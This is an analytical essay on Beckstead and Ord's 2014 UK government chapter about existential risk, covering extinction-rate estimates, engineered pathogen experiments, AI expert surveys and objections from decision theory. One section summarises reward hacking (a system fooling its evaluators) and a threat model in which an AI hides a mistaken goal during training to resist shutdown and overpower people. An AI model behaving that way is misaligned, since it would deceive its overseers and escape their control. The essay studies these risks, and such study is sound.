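# Beckstead and Ord's 2014 case for governments managing existential risk from new technologies

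## The chapter and what it asked governments to do

*Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (2014) is a six-page chapter by the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord about technologies that might end human life or permanently ruin its prospects. They wrote it for the first annual report of the UK's Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who advises the prime minister and cabinet. They argue that governments should investigate and prepare for such catastrophes even though they are unlikely. Their main examples are engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence (AI).

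Both authors worked at the University of Oxford in 2014. Beckstead was a research fellow in the philosophy department and at the Future of Humanity Institute, a multidisciplinary centre for research on humanity's long-term prospects. Ord was a fellow in a programme on the impacts of future technology at the Oxford Martin School.

### Publication and official standing

The Government Office for Science, which the adviser leads, published the annual report on 19 November 2014 as two companion documents with different authors and authority. The longer one, *Innovation: Managing Risk, Not Avoiding It. Evidence and Case Studies* (2014), is the evidence volume. It contains twelve chapters and 26 case studies by unpaid contributors, mostly academics and business people from outside government. Beckstead and Ord wrote Chapter 10, on pages 115 to 120. Other contributors wrote about genetically modified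 crops, hydraulic fracturing, flooding and how people judge everyday risks. According to a notice at the front, the contributors' views are not the policy of any government, and Mark Walport, the adviser at the time, repeated in his foreword that the views were personal.

Walport wrote the main report with Claire Craig, a director at his office. *Innovation: Managing Risk, Not Avoiding It* (2014) is about ten pages long and is the only place the official recommendations appear. Walport and Craig present it as their response to the evidence. They ask the government to develop the National Risk Register, its public assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. They also want debates about a new technology to start from specific uses of it, and regulators to be accountable for what they block as well as what they allow. They give Chapter 10 a single paragraph and do not mention existential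 risk in any of their recommendations.

Even the adviser's own recommendations are not binding. The adviser reports to the Cabinet Secretary, a senior civil servant, and co-chairs the Council for Science and Technology, according to the National Audit Office's *A Short Guide to the Government Office for Science* (2017). Nine days before the report came out, Walport told members of parliament that every department should ideally have a chief scientific adviser, but that he had no authority over the matter, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014). He also called science one of several lenses through which policymakers look at a decision.

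The chapter is expert evidence to government. When the Future of Humanity Institute announced the publication, it wrote that the chief adviser's report "has included a chapter on existential risk". That is true of the two documents taken together, but a reader could mistake it for an endorsement by the adviser.

### The main terms

Beckstead and Ord define an existential risk as one that could bring humanity to an early end, or could permanently and drastically destroy its potential to develop in desirable ways. This includes some outcomes that people would survive, such as an irreversible collapse of civilisation. It excludes a disaster that killed many millions but left the survivors able to rebuild.

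Natural risks include asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, while anthropogenic risks, such as nuclear war, come from human action. Pandemics can be either, since a disease may pass to people from wild animals or come from a virus that someone altered in a laboratory to make it deadlier.

The argument relies heavily on two concepts from economics. The expected cost of a harm is its probability multiplied by its size, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that would kill a billion people has an expected cost of a million deaths. A global public good is a benefit that reaches everyone in the world whether or not they paid for it. Protection against human extinction is an example, since no country could provide it to its own citizens alone.

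### The argument in outline

Beckstead and Ord move from the record of past technology to a conclusion about what governments should do now. Their reasoning has eight steps:

1. Technology has so far done far more good than harm. Over 150 years average income in the UK rose more than sevenfold in real terms and life expectancy doubled from about 40 to 80, and these gains already take account of the accidents and side effects along the way.
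2. A few technologies of the coming decades may be exceptions without precedent. Biologists might become able to make weapons worse than any known disease, a single country might alter the global climate, and AI might give one country a decisive strategic advantage.
3. Human-made existential risks are probably larger than natural ones. Humans have survived natural hazards for some 200,000 years, but came close to nuclear war within two decades of inventing the atomic bomb.
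4. Experts disagree about AI, so nobody can rule out that it poses a genuine risk. Researchers who answered a survey gave a noticeable probability to an extremely bad outcome, while a panel of leading researchers was sceptical of radical scenarios.
5. The stakes are so large that even a very small probability can carry an unacceptable expected cost.
6. Societies usually learn to manage a danger by trial and error, and they cannot rely on that method when the first error may be the last.
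7. Markets and political systems provide too little protection. The benefits are spread across the whole world and future generations, while the costs of regulation fall on particular industries and regulators.
8. Governments should therefore investigate these risks and develop responses, even while both the threat and the remedies remain uncertain.

The conclusion depends much more on the claim about stakes than on the claim that human-made risks are larger than natural ones. Someone who thinks the two kinds of risk are equally large could still agree that governments should look into AI. But people can imagine any number of strange disasters that nobody can strictly rule out, so the mere possibility of a disaster is not enough to justify public effort. For Beckstead and Ord, the size of the possible loss provides the justification.

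Beckstead and Ord also try to exclude far-fetched risks by calling for reasonable steps only against those with "a sufficient baseline of scientific plausibility". They do not say where that baseline lies or who should judge it, which makes it hard for a government to decide which speculative dangers deserve attention.

Beckstead and Ord write that pandemics currently pose a greater threat than the engineered pathogens they describe, and that progress in biology may help to reduce that threat. But they are concerned about what may become possible as the technology matures over the next few decades.

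### The geoengineering case study

A one-page case study of geoengineering by Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh interrupts the chapter at page 117. Price was then academic director of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and Ó hÉigeartaigh was its executive director. CSER described their page as a complement to the chapter. Beckstead and Ord name geoengineering as a possible source of existential risk, but the analysis of it is by Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh.

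Geoengineering is the deliberate use of technology to change the Earth on a planetary scale, usually to counter global warming. One proposal is to pump sulphate aerosols, which have a cooling effect, into the high atmosphere. Another is to seed parts of the ocean with iron so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh mainly argue that a technology intended to help may bring a small, hard-to-assess chance of global catastrophe, and that governments cannot avoid choosing, because doing nothing is also a decision with long-term effects.

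Several features make the choice harder. Nobody can try the technology out in one country and keep the consequences there. A decision may also be difficult to reverse, because the planet might warm rapidly if a programme of aerosol spraying stopped suddenly. One nation, or even one wealthy individual, could in principle go ahead without asking anyone else.

Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh also point out that geoengineering differs from the other technologies in that the world can decline to use it, at least for now. Short-term benefits and commercial interests will drive the development of the others, so the practical task is to steer that development away from catastrophe. This helps to explain why a chapter about human extinction contains so little about banning technologies.

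### What Beckstead and Ord recommend

The recommendations are scattered through the chapter. Gathered together, they make a short list:

- Governments should consider existential risks from new technologies in their horizon scanning, foresight programmes, assessments of risk and uncertainty, and policy-oriented research. Beckstead and Ord apply this explicitly to the long-term risks of AI, where they also want deeper investigation of the problem and of possible responses.
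- Governments should maintain and develop adaptive institutions, and should make sure that the bodies responsible for monitoring these risks and for developing policy are fit for purpose.
- For biology, governments should continue to develop policy research, an intelligence service that can find out how people are misusing the technology, and a mature and adaptive system for regulating civilian use of materials.

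Beckstead and Ord give biology specific attention because they think a single undetected terrorist group might be able to engineer a virus once the field has matured. This takes modest knowledge and equipment compared with building a nuclear weapon. Controls on rare materials, which help to contain nuclear weapons, would be less useful against such a group, so Beckstead and Ord are interested in intelligence about misuse.

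Horizon scanning is a government's systematic search for future threats and opportunities. *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, published by the Government Office for Science, gives the definition now in official use, which comes from a 2013 review by Jon Day and specifies a search that looks beyond the current parliamentary term. Foresight is a wider family of methods that includes horizon scanning and writing scenarios of what the future might be like. Beckstead and Ord make their request because a government that has not thought about a technology beforehand will have little time to react if it develops unexpectedly fast.

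The UK government was already set up to do this. Most departments did some horizon scanning, and in March 2014 the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science merged their units into one team to bring the results together (Cabinet Office, *Introduction to the Horizon Scanning Programme Team*, 2014). Walport told the Science and Technology Committee that November that the major projects under way included future cities and ageing. So the chapter's main request was that existing officials add a subject to their work.

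It is less certain that those officials were well placed to take it up. In May 2014 the same committee had criticised the government's horizon-scanning programme for lacking transparency and failing to take in outside views, according to the UK Parliament's *Flawed 'horizon scanning' programme an 'echo chamber' for Government views* (2014). Much of the thinking on existential risk was going on outside government, in places such as Oxford and Cambridge.

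Beckstead and Ord ask for the "continuing development" of "an intelligence service", alongside research and regulation. They do not propose a new agency, although the phrase might suggest one, and they describe a function without giving it an organisation or a remit. They also propose no ban on any technology and no rule for AI developers, and they name no sum of money.

Beckstead and Ord also never say that reducing existential risk should come before other claims on public money and attention, and they don't compare it with spending on health, flood defences or anything else. A reader can infer such a priority from their premise that even a tiny probability of extinction carries an unacceptably large expected loss, since reducing that probability might then seem to deserve precedence over many ordinary programmes. However, the action they request is modest relative to the danger they describe.

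### The more specific proposals of the policy brief

Two months earlier, Beckstead and Ord had published a much more detailed set of ideas in *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a Future of Humanity Institute policy brief that they wrote with Nick Bostrom, Niel Bowerman, Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Ó hÉigeartaigh. The brief is the first source that the chapter cites, and several passages of the chapter repeat it almost word for word. Unlike the chapter, the brief also covers distributed manufacturing, meaning technology such as 3D printing that lets people make products, including weapons, without a central factory.

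The seven authors list sixteen measures. To improve knowledge of the risks, they suggest an independent review modelled on the Stern Review, the study of the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government. They want governments to include these risks in risk registers and pay scientists to report on dangers from their own fields. For long-range forecasting, they recommend joining or imitating a US intelligence programme for predicting world events, and using prediction markets, in which people bet money on what will happen. Better forecasts would give governments more time to respond.

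Other measures would change what laboratories and companies do. Scientists and engineers could report safety concerns anonymously to a government contact point, much as the public can call an anti-terrorism hotline. Research institutes in dangerous fields would have to insure themselves against catastrophic accidents. This is meant to make them bear some of the cost of the risks they create, so that they have a financial reason to choose the safer of two lines of research that promise similar benefits. Companies that manufacture DNA to order would have to screen each order for toxicity and infectivity, verify the customer's identity and keep records for any later investigation.

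Unlike the chapter, the brief includes a concrete measure for AI. The authors propose that governments subsidise safe virtual environments for developing and testing AI, so that developers would test new systems there by default. They also propose vaccines and drugs that doctors could adapt quickly to new diseases, early-warning systems for biological threats, and emergency plans for keeping society running while key decision-makers are ill.

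Little of this appears in recognisable form in the chapter beyond the request for horizon scanning and risk assessment, and Beckstead and Ord give no reason for leaving the rest out. The brief had described many of the risks as still too poorly understood for anyone to be confident in policies against a specific outcome, and had offered its list as a starting point for specialists to revise.

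## Evidence that the risks are real: history, laboratory results and expert opinion

Beckstead and Ord use history to compare natural and human-made risk, animal experiments as evidence about engineered pathogens, and researchers' opinions as evidence about AI. The evidence on natural risk is by far the strongest.

### The length of the human record

Suppose humanity faces the same probability p of natural extinction in every century. Its chance of surviving n centuries is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If p were 1 in 500, their chance of surviving that long would have been 1.8%. Since they did survive, the true risk is probably lower than 1 in 500 per century.

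Beckstead and Ord repeat the calculation for *Homo erectus*, an ancestor of modern humans that lasted about 1.8 million years, or 18,000 centuries, using a risk of 1 in 5,000 per century. They write that both results are below 2%, but the second is 2.7%. A risk of 1 in 4,600 would give 2%, and the difference between that and 1 in 5,000 does not affect their argument.

Ord later returned to the problem with two Oxford colleagues in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019). They use a yearly extinction risk r, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−rt). A yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 would make 200,000 years of survival a one-in-a-million event, so they treat any higher risk as practically ruled out. A risk of 1 in 87,000 would make it a one-in-ten event, which gives a tighter upper limit but less confidence. If they count from the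 origin of the genus *Homo* about two million years ago, the tighter limit falls to 1 in 870,000. The one-in-a-million and one-in-ten figures are the chances of surviving that long at a given level of risk, not the probability that the risk is that high, which also depends on prior beliefs about the risk.

The calculation assumes that the risk is constant, or at least that the present resembles the past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their result to dangers that have stayed the same or declined, so it does not cover a natural disease that spreads further because people now travel by air. Such a disease could carry a yearly extinction risk above 1 in 1,000 only if modern conditions had multiplied the natural risk at least fourteenfold.

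*Homo erectus* lasted longer than most species in the human family, but choosing a shorter-lived one would not have changed the conclusion that natural extinction risk is low. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that the median species in the family lasted about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps. Even the shorter figure implies a constant risk of only about 1 in 9,000 per century. The frequency of known hazards is also consistent with a low risk. Asteroids more than five kilometres wide hit the Earth about once in six million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years.

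### Whether survivors can trust their own history

Only a species that has survived can look back at its past, so humans would find a record of survival however dangerous that past had been. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people therefore systematically underestimate how often catastrophes that destroy observers occur.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to measure the possible error. They modelled how long humans took to become capable of studying their own history, for instance by developing language and science. If that step could happen early by chance, the error is small. In a very dangerous world, the few populations that survived to reach it would mostly have done so quickly, so their histories would be short, whereas human history is long. In the simplest model, allowing for the error raises the upper limit on the risk by less than a factor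 of two.

The error becomes serious only if the step takes an almost fixed time, close to the full 200,000 years, because every surviving observer would then see a long record and could learn nothing from it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because modern behaviour such as making art appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before it spread through Europe and western Asia.

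Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no bias to correct. A Martian whose existence did not depend on what happens on Earth would regard 200,000 years without human extinction as good evidence that the risk is low. A human historian knows the same facts about Earth, and being human rather than Martian provides no further evidence about the risk. According to Thomas, earlier researchers take the existence of human observers for granted and overlook that it is itself evidence of a fairly safe environment. Restoring that evidence to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' model leaves the original upper bounds on the risk unchanged.

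Philosophers still disagree about how to reason from facts about who one is, so Thomas may not have settled the matter. But the estimate of natural risk stays low under both replies.

### From nuclear war to extinction

Beckstead and Ord contrast this long record with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President John F. Kennedy later said that the chance of nuclear war during the crisis had seemed to him "somewhere between one out of three and even". They think it is unclear whether humanity could get through 500 or 5,000 centuries of such dangers without a technological catastrophe.

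The fossil figures in this comparison are for extinction, whereas Kennedy's odds were for war, and a nuclear war could kill an enormous number of people without ending the species. His odds were also an impression recalled afterwards.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, by filling the sky with smoke and ruining harvests. On that assumption, even the lower of Kennedy's odds would imply an extinction risk of about 1 in 3,000 for 1962, more than four times their most cautious yearly ceiling on natural risk. However, 1962 was an exceptionally dangerous year. Spread over the roughly eighty years since the first atomic bombs, the same risk comes to about 1 in 240,000 a year, which is below both ceilings drawn from the 200,000-year record. Kennedy's odds alone therefore can't show that human-made risk is greater than natural risk. But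 the natural figures are only ceilings, and the true natural risk may be far lower, which would strengthen the argument.

Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, put existential risk over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 3% from engineered pandemics and 10% from AI. He also put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%, which implies that about one such war in fifty would permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

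| Source of risk | Risk per century | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, from 200,000 years of survival | Below 1 in 500 | Beckstead and Ord |
| Natural, from *Homo erectus* | Below 1 in 5,000 | Beckstead and Ord |
| Natural, from the genus *Homo* | Below about 1 in 8,700 | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, converted from a yearly figure |
| Nuclear war | About 1 in 1,000 | Ord's judgement in 2020 |
| Engineered pandemics | About 1 in 30 | Ord's judgement in 2020 |
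| AI | About 1 in 10 | Ord's judgement in 2020 |

The natural figures cover only extinction, while Ord's also include an irreversible collapse. Even so, his estimate for nuclear war is higher than some of the natural ceilings and lower than another. This makes nuclear war a poor example for the chapter's purpose, although it is the only technology in the table with a history of close calls. The claim that human-made risk is much greater than natural risk therefore depends on engineered pandemics and AI, which have no comparable record. Ord reached his figure for AI by combining a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance that it would then lead to existential catastrophe. Both numbers are judgements, and since Ord co-wrote the chapter, they are not independent support for its claim.

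### Engineered pathogens

Natural selection tends to limit how destructive a disease can be, because a pathogen that killed all its hosts would disappear with them. Beckstead and Ord worry that people could engineer a pathogen that exceeds this limit, and they describe experiments on two viruses.

Mousepox does not normally kill mice. In 2001 Australian researchers accidentally produced a version with a fatality rate of 60%, even in mice that were immune to the original. By 2003 a team led by Mark Buller had raised the rate to 100%, though it also found treatments that protected the animals. Other researchers produced strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets.

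Scientists disagreed about whether the flu experiments were worth doing. Supporters said the work had improved understanding of how flu viruses adapt to new hosts, and had helped with vaccines and the monitoring of outbreaks. Critics replied that it did little for vaccines, and that laboratories often sequence natural flu samples too late for the findings to help with monitoring. They added that genes interact, so a change that matters in one strain may not have the same effect in another. Beckstead and Ord report both positions without choosing between them.

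These results fall far short of showing that a pathogen could cause human extinction. The mousepox work concerned deadliness, the ferret work concerned spread, and both were done in animals. Beckstead and Ord cite no experiment that combined the two properties in a human disease. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out that a catastrophe would need to eliminate virtually all humans across a wide range of environments and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People would also be trying to stop the pathogen, as Buller's team did with its treatments.

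Beckstead and Ord rely on three writers for the claim that an engineered pandemic could cause extinction: the judge Richard Posner, the technologist Nathan Myhrvold and the astronomer Martin Rees. None of them is a biologist. They also quote George Church, a pioneer of synthetic biology, who considered misuse unlikely but thought its consequences could exceed those of chemical and nuclear weapons. Church does not mention extinction in that passage. According to Shulman and Thornley, the median participant in a 2008 survey of specialists at a conference on global catastrophes saw a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100, and a 2% chance that one would cause extinction. People who attend such a conference are probably more worried than most.

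The experiments do support the more modest claim that researchers can make a virus considerably more dangerous than the natural one, and may do so by accident. That is a good reason for governments to watch the field, even if nobody can use the experiments to estimate the probability of extinction.

### What AI researchers thought in 2014

Beckstead and Ord had no experiment to cite for AI, so they relied on expert opinion. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) had asked the 100 most-cited living AI researchers when they expected high-level machine intelligence, defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Among the 29 who replied, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that such a machine would exist by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070.

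The researchers were then asked to assume that such machines would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity. The results were 60% for a good effect (including 20% for an extremely good one), 19% for a roughly neutral effect and 21% for a bad one. The 21% included 8% for the worst option, described in the questionnaire as existential catastrophe.

Beckstead and Ord mistakenly attribute these percentages to the median respondent, but Müller and Bostrom state that they are means. The sum also suggests this, because the means of answers that each add up to 100 must also add up to 100, while medians usually don't. This error matters more than the one in the survival calculation. If the median were 8%, at least half the researchers would have given 8% or more, but a mean of about 8% could arise if three of the 29 had answered 80% and everyone else zero. So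 the figure cannot support Beckstead and Ord's later remark that many of these researchers thought the risk was far from negligible.

Beckstead and Ord warned that AI researchers are experts in building systems, not in forecasting social consequences, and that past predictions about AI have a mixed record. They added that the answers express personal confidence and that 29 people may not represent the field. They also avoided the most alarming numbers. Müller and Bostrom surveyed three other groups, and the average probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome was 18% across all 170 replies and 24% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's.

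The low response rate is still a problem, because people who find the whole question silly may not answer it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI whom Müller and Bostrom had invited as part of another group, refused to fill in "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 17 of the non-respondents among the top 100 and got two more replies, both expecting high-level machine intelligence sooner than the earlier respondents in that group had. Two replies are far too few to show whether non-respondents held different views, and the comparison covered only when such machines would arrive, not how dangerous they would be. The survey was also not wholly independent of the chapter, since Ord had helped to word the questionnaire.

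Beckstead and Ord contrast the survey with the views of a more sceptical group, about 20 leading researchers whom the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) brought together in February 2009. The panel doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), recommended telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely.

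Beckstead and Ord object that the panel included nobody who shared the concerns it was assessing, gave no reasons for its scepticism and treated such worries as science fiction. They are right that the panel gave no reasons. But it is odd that they use the survey as evidence that the panel misjudged opinion in its own field, because they had just warned readers not to take the survey at face value, and they doubt that anyone has real expertise in the long-term future of AI.

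The panel was also more open to the question than its scepticism suggests. According to Horvitz and Selman, its members saw value in research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted technical work on the likelihood and risks of an intelligence explosion. Beckstead and Ord quote the request for verification research but leave out the request for work on an intelligence explosion, which is close to their own. About five years after the panel, Selman wrote in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their view. He thought the main reason was that machines were finally starting to see and hear.

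Beckstead and Ord base their case about AI on this disagreement, which is a fair reason to look into the question but does not make catastrophe likely. They also never explain how AI would cause one. Their one concrete scenario is that a single country gains a decisive advantage, and they don't say how that would lead to extinction or permanent ruin.

### Later surveys

Much larger surveys have since superseded the one with 29 replies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 9%, to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Well over half gave at least 5%, and 38% gave at least 10%. This is the evidence of widespread concern that the chapter lacked. The median had also been 5% in similar surveys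 in 2016 and 2022, although a 2019 survey of 524 researchers by another team found a median of 2%.

Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same chance that machines could do every occupation only by 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same. Respondents asked to name a year for a given probability expected the first milestone twice as soon as those asked to name a probability for a given year. The overall forecast for that milestone had moved 13 years closer since 2022.

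Other forecasters are much less worried. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts in the same study gave 3%. Nobody has a record of predicting extinctions, so it is hard to say which group's judgement deserves more weight.

AI researchers agree more about what to do. In 2023, 70% thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did, up from 49% in 2016. Yet 55% thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. Some researchers evidently believe that much of the public alarm is mistaken but still want more work on the problem, which is roughly the position Beckstead and Ord recommended to governments.

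The AAAI convened another panel in 2024 and 2025, with 24 researchers, 17 topics and a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports that 76% of respondents thought enlarging current language models alone was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. They were judging one method, not the danger of AI, and the technology has advanced a great deal since. A more relevant result, which van der Weij notes in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, is that 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing general intelligence directly.

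### How AI might cause a catastrophe

Shulman and Thornley give the kind of explanation the chapter left out. Developers train an AI system with a reward function, a rule that scores its outputs, and adjust the system until it scores well. Writing a rule that captures everything the developers want is very hard, so a system may find a way to score well that they never intended. One program paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. A robot hand exploited the camera angle so that human evaluators believed it was completing its task.

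A system can also learn the wrong goal even when it is trained with a sound rule. Researchers trained a model to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the model still navigated skilfully, but it ignored the coin and went to the right.

Shulman and Thornley argue that a much more capable system with a mistaken goal could learn that it would fail to achieve that goal if people switched it off or changed it. This would give it a reason to behave well in training and hide that goal until it, or many such systems together, could overcome any human response. Competition between companies and between countries might lead developers to release such systems before they were safe.

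The recorded cases show that training can produce behaviour and goals that nobody wanted, which supports the early steps of this argument. None of them shows a system taking control from people. Shulman and Thornley wrote that such failures had mattered little so far because developers could shut a system down or correct its reward function. That ability is less reassuring now that companies let AI agents act for long periods with little supervision.

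## The theoretical argument for government action: stakes, markets and politics

The probability of catastrophe from engineered pathogens or AI is very uncertain. Beckstead and Ord think governments should act anyway, because the stakes are so high that "even an extremely small risk can carry an unacceptably large expected cost". They take this claim from Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) and Jason Matheny's article *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007).

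Posner and Matheny argue for government action in different ways. Shulman and Thornley cite Posner as a precedent for judging catastrophes by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They write that Matheny counted the lives of future generations and compared the result with what governments normally pay to save a life. They object that a government that funded everything that passed this test would spend far more than most of its citizens would accept.

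### Putting a price on catastrophe

In an example in the Future of Humanity Institute policy brief, Beckstead, Ord and their co-authors calculate the present value of all future world output. They assume that the world economy, which then produced about $70 trillion a year, never grows. They discount the future at 3% a year, so that a dollar next year counts for 3% less than a dollar now. The present value is then $70 trillion divided by 0.03, or a little over $2,000 trillion.

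Beckstead and Ord then assume a 10% risk of technological catastrophe per century, spread evenly at 0.1% a year. They assume that a catastrophe would destroy a tenth of the total value, or $200 trillion. The expected cost is 0.1% of that, or $200 billion a year.

The $200 billion estimate changes in proportion to each input. A discount rate of 1% would raise it to about $700 billion, and a risk of 1% per century would lower it to about $20 billion. The 10% risk comes from the 2008 conference on global catastrophes, while the loss of a tenth is an assumption that Beckstead and Ord call conservative. The estimate is for removing the entire risk. A programme that removed a hundredth of it would be worth $2 billion a year, so the case for any particular measure depends on how well it works.

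At a 3% discount rate, about 95% of the $2,000 trillion comes from the next hundred years, so the example barely accounts for the distant future. To show what is at stake over that longer period, the brief quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who calculated that 500 trillion people might still be born if humanity lasted ten million years at a constant population.

The two measures differ greatly for remote risks. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction has an expected cost of about $2 million in lost output, which any government could ignore, but an expected loss of 500,000 lives on Sagan's count. So the claim about "extremely small" risks holds only if we count the people who would never be born.

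### Tiny probabilities and enormous values

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) examine where this kind of reasoning leads in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that is good for ten years and works with probability 0.999, then for one that is good for a hundred years and works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and the person dies that night.

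Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking such gambles has one of three unattractive features:

- It may be reckless, and give up any certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of something sufficiently better.
- It may be timid, and sometimes refuse even an unlimited increase in the reward to avoid a minute drop in its probability.
- It may deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

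Maximizing expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, calls a similar view "fanaticism". On that view, however bad an outcome is, a tiny chance of some greater disaster is worse. Beckstead and Ord do not go that far, since they discuss one particular disaster. But they also multiply a small probability by a vast loss, and they give no probability below which a government should stop reasoning this way.

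One remedy is to ignore any outcome whose probability falls below some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas show that this rule could ignore an entire prospect, such as a one-in-two chance of ten happy years, because the prospect contains countless slightly different lives, each of them very improbable. They repair the rule by having it disregard only the best and worst extremes of a gamble. Even under the revised rule, creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just under the threshold would be no better than creating a single life with a probability just over it.

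Another remedy is to put an upper limit on value. If the universe were already close to that limit, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would count for almost nothing, merely because many good things had happened long ago in distant galaxies.

Recklessness has its own problems. A reckless person who thinks an infinite reward is better than any finite one must prefer even the slightest chance of it to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. They could build an extremely good society, but they devote nearly all their resources to research into infinite value, and never stop because they never become completely certain.

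Beckstead and Thomas leave the paradox unsolved. It is a serious problem for anyone who would justify public spending by a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving humanity, but it matters much less if the risk is around 1%. An American's chance of dying in a road accident over a decade is about 0.1%, and few people consider spending on road safety reckless.

### What "scientific plausibility" can exclude

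Philosophers call a related problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward tomorrow. You don't believe him, but if you give his promise any probability above zero, he can name a reward large enough to make paying look worthwhile. A government that acted on expected loss alone would be open to the same trick from anyone with an alarming enough story.

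Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, propose a "many muggers" reply. They model it on an old objection to Pascal's wager, that a different god might reward the opposite choice. For every mugger who would reward you for paying, you can imagine another who would reward you for refusing. If you have no evidence for either story, you have no reason to act on either one.

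This suggests reading Beckstead and Ord's condition that a risk be scientifically plausible as a standard of evidence. Evidence can favor one of two opposite stories over the other. The mousepox experiments give a reason to think that altered viruses could be unusually deadly, and there is no comparable evidence that failing to monitor such work would prevent a disaster. Reading the condition as a minimum probability would run into the problems with thresholds that Beckstead and Thomas describe.

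Beckstead and Ord do not apply the condition strictly to AI. They write that it is "impossible to rule out" a genuine risk, but the mugger's story cannot be ruled out either. The concern of some AI researchers adds a little support. Later cases in which trained systems pursued unintended goals are better evidence, because they support part of an explanation of how a catastrophe could happen.

A very strict standard of evidence would also be risky, because governments that wait for strong evidence about a new technology may have little time left to prepare. Beckstead and Ord point out that the bombing of Hiroshima came only six years after Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. It makes sense to require less evidence for a cheap investigation than for an expensive restriction, and Beckstead and Ord mostly ask for investigation.

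### Thorstad's objection to astronomical stakes

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts expected value for the sake of argument but questions how large the stakes are. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that people who believe existential risk is very high should usually place less value on reducing it.

His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century of human existence the same value v and the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries, because humanity will probably not last long. If the risk is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

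Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, which is the value of this century plus everything expected after it. The reduction is therefore worth f × v, which doesn't depend on r. A higher risk means more danger to remove but less future to protect, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even eliminating this century's risk (f = 1) would be worth only v, the value of one century of human life.

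Thorstad then tries assumptions more favourable to reducing the risk. The table shows the value of a one-tenth cut when the current risk is 20% per century.

| Assumption | Value of the cut, in present centuries |
|---|---|
| Constant value and constant risk | 0.1 |
| The value of a century grows steadily | 0.5 |
| The value of a century grows with the square of time | 4.5 |
| The cut applies to every future century | 0.6 |
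| Risk falls to 0.01% after 2 centuries | 160 |
| Risk falls to 0.01% after 20 centuries | 3 |
| Risk falls to 0.01% after 50 centuries | 0.1 |

Reducing existential risk has very large value only if the dangerous period is short and lasting safety follows. Thorstad compares this to a person who faces a 20% daily chance of dying. It is worth spending a great deal to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

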